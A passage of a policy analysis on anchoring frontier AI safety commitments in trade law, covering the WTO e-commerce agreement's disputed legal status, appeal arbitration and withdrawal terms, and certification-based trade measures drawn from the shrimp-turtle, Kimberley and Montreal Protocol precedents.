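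The agreement's relationship to the WTO is in dispute. The WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to receive the acceptances, and the agreement relies on WTO staff to service it. According to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, India argues that the WTO's founding treaty lets the Director-General hold only WTO agreements. India also argues that the treaty forbids the staff to take instructions from outside authorities, and that a group of only some members counts as an outside authority. It also asked whether the agreement's committee would be a WTO body.

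Trade β Blog reports that at the General Council in July, Pakistan said it did not object to the agreement's substance but shared these concerns. The United States said the agreement was "not a WTO agreement". China and Singapore defended the arrangements. The EU (2026) argued that nothing prevents members from applying an agreement before the WTO adopts it, and that non-participants lose no rights. The group sent written replies to India in September, but the dispute remains unresolved.

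The group seems right that it may make the treaty, since governments can generally agree on what they like if they respect other countries' rights. Its claim to the use of WTO staff is less certain. But Third World Network, a critic of the agreement, points out that the participants could name one of their own governments to receive the acceptances, so the damage would be limited even if India won that argument.

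AI principles could eventually become part of this agreement. Its preamble recognises the importance of developing digital technologies safely, and its review clause lets parties raise new issues. The parties would have to agree on an amendment by consensus. Once two thirds had accepted it, it would normally take effect, but only for those that had accepted it. However, neither the United States nor Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, was among the 66.

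### Who would enforce the promises?

The WTO's Appellate Body still cannot hear appeals because the United States has blocked appointments to it for years. A losing government can therefore escape a ruling by appealing it. In December 2025, the General Council's chair said that positions on dispute settlement reform had not "shifted dramatically", according to SUFE's *Members review possible deliverables for MC14 at final 2025 General Council meeting*.

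If the United States attached AI principles to its schedule of commitments and then lost a case about them, it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, and keep its measure in place. The Reference Paper was enforced against Mexico partly because Mexico chose not to appeal, and few governments could count on the losing side to do the same in a dispute about frontier AI.

Since 2020 the European Union, China and some other members have worked around the problem by agreeing to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. Neither the United States nor India has joined. In 2025 arbitrators ruled largely for the European Union against China in a case about patent litigation, so two large rivals have been willing to use the system against each other.

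The Agreement on Electronic Commerce includes such arbitration. A panel hears a complaint in the ordinary way, and any appeal goes to three arbitrators from the existing pool instead of the Appellate Body, which has no members. The arbitrators consider only questions of law and have 90 days to decide, though the two sides can extend this. Their award is final without a vote by the other parties. Governments therefore can't escape a ruling by appealing to a body that is unable to hear the case. An AI agreement should copy this procedure.

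The penalties are weaker than the WTO's. The interim arrangements borrow the WTO's rules on retaliation but apply them only to the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. A country that wins a dispute therefore seems able to suspend only its obligations under that agreement, such as the promise not to charge duties on electronic transmissions. It could not raise tariffs on the losing country's cars above the WTO limit, so that country's trade ministry would have less reason to press its regulator to comply.

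The ways of adopting AI principles also differ in how easily a government can back out:

| | In GATS schedules | In a separate agreement like the one on e-commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop its adoption | An objecting member can delay it | Nobody outside the group |
| Who may bring a complaint | Any WTO member | Parties only |
| What happens on appeal | The case may stall, unless both sides have agreed to arbitration | Arbitrators decide |
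| What a winner may suspend | WTO trade commitments | Apparently only duties under the agreement |
| How a government leaves | It renegotiates and compensates | It gives 60 days' notice |

Sixty days' notice of withdrawal is very short for a safety agreement. A government that expected to lose a case, or whose leading developer wanted to release a model that had failed a test, could leave. An AI agreement would need a longer notice period, perhaps a year, with the testing duty still applying to models already under development.

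The Agreement on Electronic Commerce also lets any two parties decline to apply it to each other when one of them joins. Under a similar AI agreement, the United States and China could both sign and have no obligations to each other. The agreement also shields the poorest countries from disputes for seven years. That is reasonable for electronic invoices, but in an AI agreement it would leave other parties unable to bring a case if a developer moved to one of those countries to avoid testing.

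A company wronged by a government would also have no direct remedy. Under the European Commission's draft decision, companies could not rely on the Agreement on Electronic Commerce in EU courts, so they would have to ask a government to bring a case. Even with quick arbitration, the case could outlast a frontier model's lead over its rivals, so most developers would benefit more from a quick domestic review than from the trade panel.

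### What could governments offer each other?

In 1997 governments could trade one market for another, and each side could see what it was getting.

AI safety gives governments less to exchange than telecommunications did. If one country tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons, everyone is safer, including countries that test nothing. A country with lax rules may even attract developers. So governments that accept safety duties need something they can withhold from those that don't.

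Access to models and compute is the obvious benefit to offer countries that join. The American order of June 2026 showed foreign customers that they could lose a frontier model overnight, so they would value a promise against arbitrary cut-offs. That promise might attract countries to an agreement, as the prospect of cheaper calls did in 1997. The promise would need an exception for customers who misuse a model, and should apply only in countries that enforce the agreed safety tests.

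**The United States** would have to give up the most. It has the leading closed models, its developers already sell them abroad, and a binding promise would restrict its use of orders like the one in June. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later it agreed to a dialogue with China on advanced AI, but a dialogue commits it to much less than a treaty would.

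The September 2026 accord between the companies and President Trump also falls well short of such an instrument, because it is voluntary and no foreign government can enforce it. But its provision for outside auditors could become a domestic practice that the US government later finds easy to promise other countries, much as many governments in 1997 committed to reforms they had already chosen.

The United States objected to this e-commerce agreement but does not oppose small-group deals in general. Kanth (2026) recounts in *MC14* that Washington pressed for the e-commerce talks in 2017 but did not join the resulting agreement. When the United States declined to sign the text in 2024, it cited the privacy and security exceptions, according to Inside Trade. It then led the smaller pact on customs duties, and its ambassador told the General Council that it would not "sit idly" waiting for all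 166 members, as Nation Thailand reports. An AI text that allowed panels to review security claims would probably meet American resistance too.

**China** supports the e-commerce agreement that the United States rejects. Its commerce minister, Wang Wentao, hoped the WTO would "play a greater role in shaping digital trade rules". In 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. It would probably want easier access to chips in return for any binding promise, and could offer safeguards on open-weight models or steadier supplies of minerals. But the e-commerce text was easier for China to accept because negotiators left out rules on data flows and source code, and allowing inspection of Chinese models would be a much larger concession.

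The European Union has the most to gain from a common text because it already regulates general-purpose models, and its developers would be at less of a disadvantage if other countries imposed similar tests. It has also accepted binding arbitration in the e-commerce agreement. It can offer access to a large market, but has fewer frontier models of its own to promise access to.

Many states without frontier developers would want reliable access to models, help with testing and a share of public compute. Some have strong bargaining positions, including Taiwan, which has chip factories, and the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Poorer states have less to offer beyond their markets and sites for data centres, and they may fear that a safety agreement would mostly give rich countries reasons to refuse them models.

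The 1997 deal depended on agreement among five large participants, and a deal on frontier AI may depend on even fewer. An agreement that included the United States and China but few others could cover most frontier developers. If either country stayed out, some of the most capable models would fall outside the agreement, even if it had sixty members.

### AI chapters in free trade agreements

Governments could avoid the WTO's consensus rule by putting AI principles in a free trade agreement. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, already commits its parties to endeavour to promote ethical frameworks for AI. A government could hardly lose a case under that wording, but a similar agreement could require tests and let a panel enforce the requirement.

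This method has one legal advantage, which is that the WTO exempts broad free trade agreements from the most-favoured-nation rule. To qualify under Article V of the GATS, a services agreement must have "substantial sectoral coverage". Two countries could therefore promise each other preferential access to AI models as part of a wide-ranging deal, but not in an agreement about AI alone.

Using free trade agreements has practical drawbacks. Existing agreements cover some pairs of countries but not others, and the United States and China have none with each other. Separate agreements could also leave a developer facing different tests in different countries. Malaysia's promise to the United States on source code shows how the stronger party can use such an agreement to limit what the weaker one may inspect. A chapter that guaranteed regulators the right to inspect would be a better start, especially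 if several agreements used the same wording.

### A safety treaty backed by trade measures

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a separate body, the International AI Organization, to set minimum standards for civilian AI. It would certify jurisdictions, not individual companies or models, and a country would pass if its regulator applied the standards properly. The proposal has precedents in the international bodies that check how well countries supervise aviation and fight money laundering.

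Certified countries would apply pressure through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. This gives certified countries something to withhold, and a government that wanted both chips and customers would have good reason to regulate. The scheme would not cover military AI.

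A WTO case about shrimp suggests how those restrictions would fare. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban's aim fell within an exception to WTO rules, but found that the ban discriminated unjustifiably between countries. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, had negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when they were caught with turtle-safe nets. After the United States made its rules more flexible and tried to negotiate more widely, the Appellate Body upheld them in 2001.

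Certifying jurisdictions raises the same objection, that safe products are excluded because of where they come from. If a developer in an uncertified country has a model that passes every test, refusing the model because the country has a poor regulator would be hard to justify, unless the test results depended on supervision that the regulator could not provide. The treaty should therefore let such a developer apply directly to the organisation. It should also accept different national laws that achieve the same safety, and keep certification open to every country on the same terms.

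The American shrimp ban relied on an exception for measures "relating to" conservation. A ban on dangerous AI would more likely rely on the exception for protecting human life, which is harder to meet because the measure must be "necessary". Blocking access to a model that helps people make viruses might meet that test, but blocking imports of a chair because its designer used an uncertified model probably would not. The chair is harmless, and the ban's real purpose would be to pressure another government. Customs officers would also struggle to identify which chairs were designed with such a model.

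The members could ask the WTO for a waiver. It granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds from financing rebel wars by barring trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. In practice WTO members decide on waivers by consensus, so the governments targeted by the AI restrictions could object.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a better model. It restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members but allows exemptions for those that meet its standards. No government has challenged these restrictions at the WTO, probably because nearly every country joined the treaty. Broad membership protected the restrictions better than a good legal defence would have, and an AI treaty would need similarly broad membership before its members could use trade measures with little risk of a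 challenge.

Chip export restrictions are the easiest of these measures to enforce because the exporting country can stop a shipment, although a ban would need an exception from Article XI of the GATT. A ban on foreign AI services could be effective against companies that need paying customers. Neither measure would do much about model weights that people had already downloaded.
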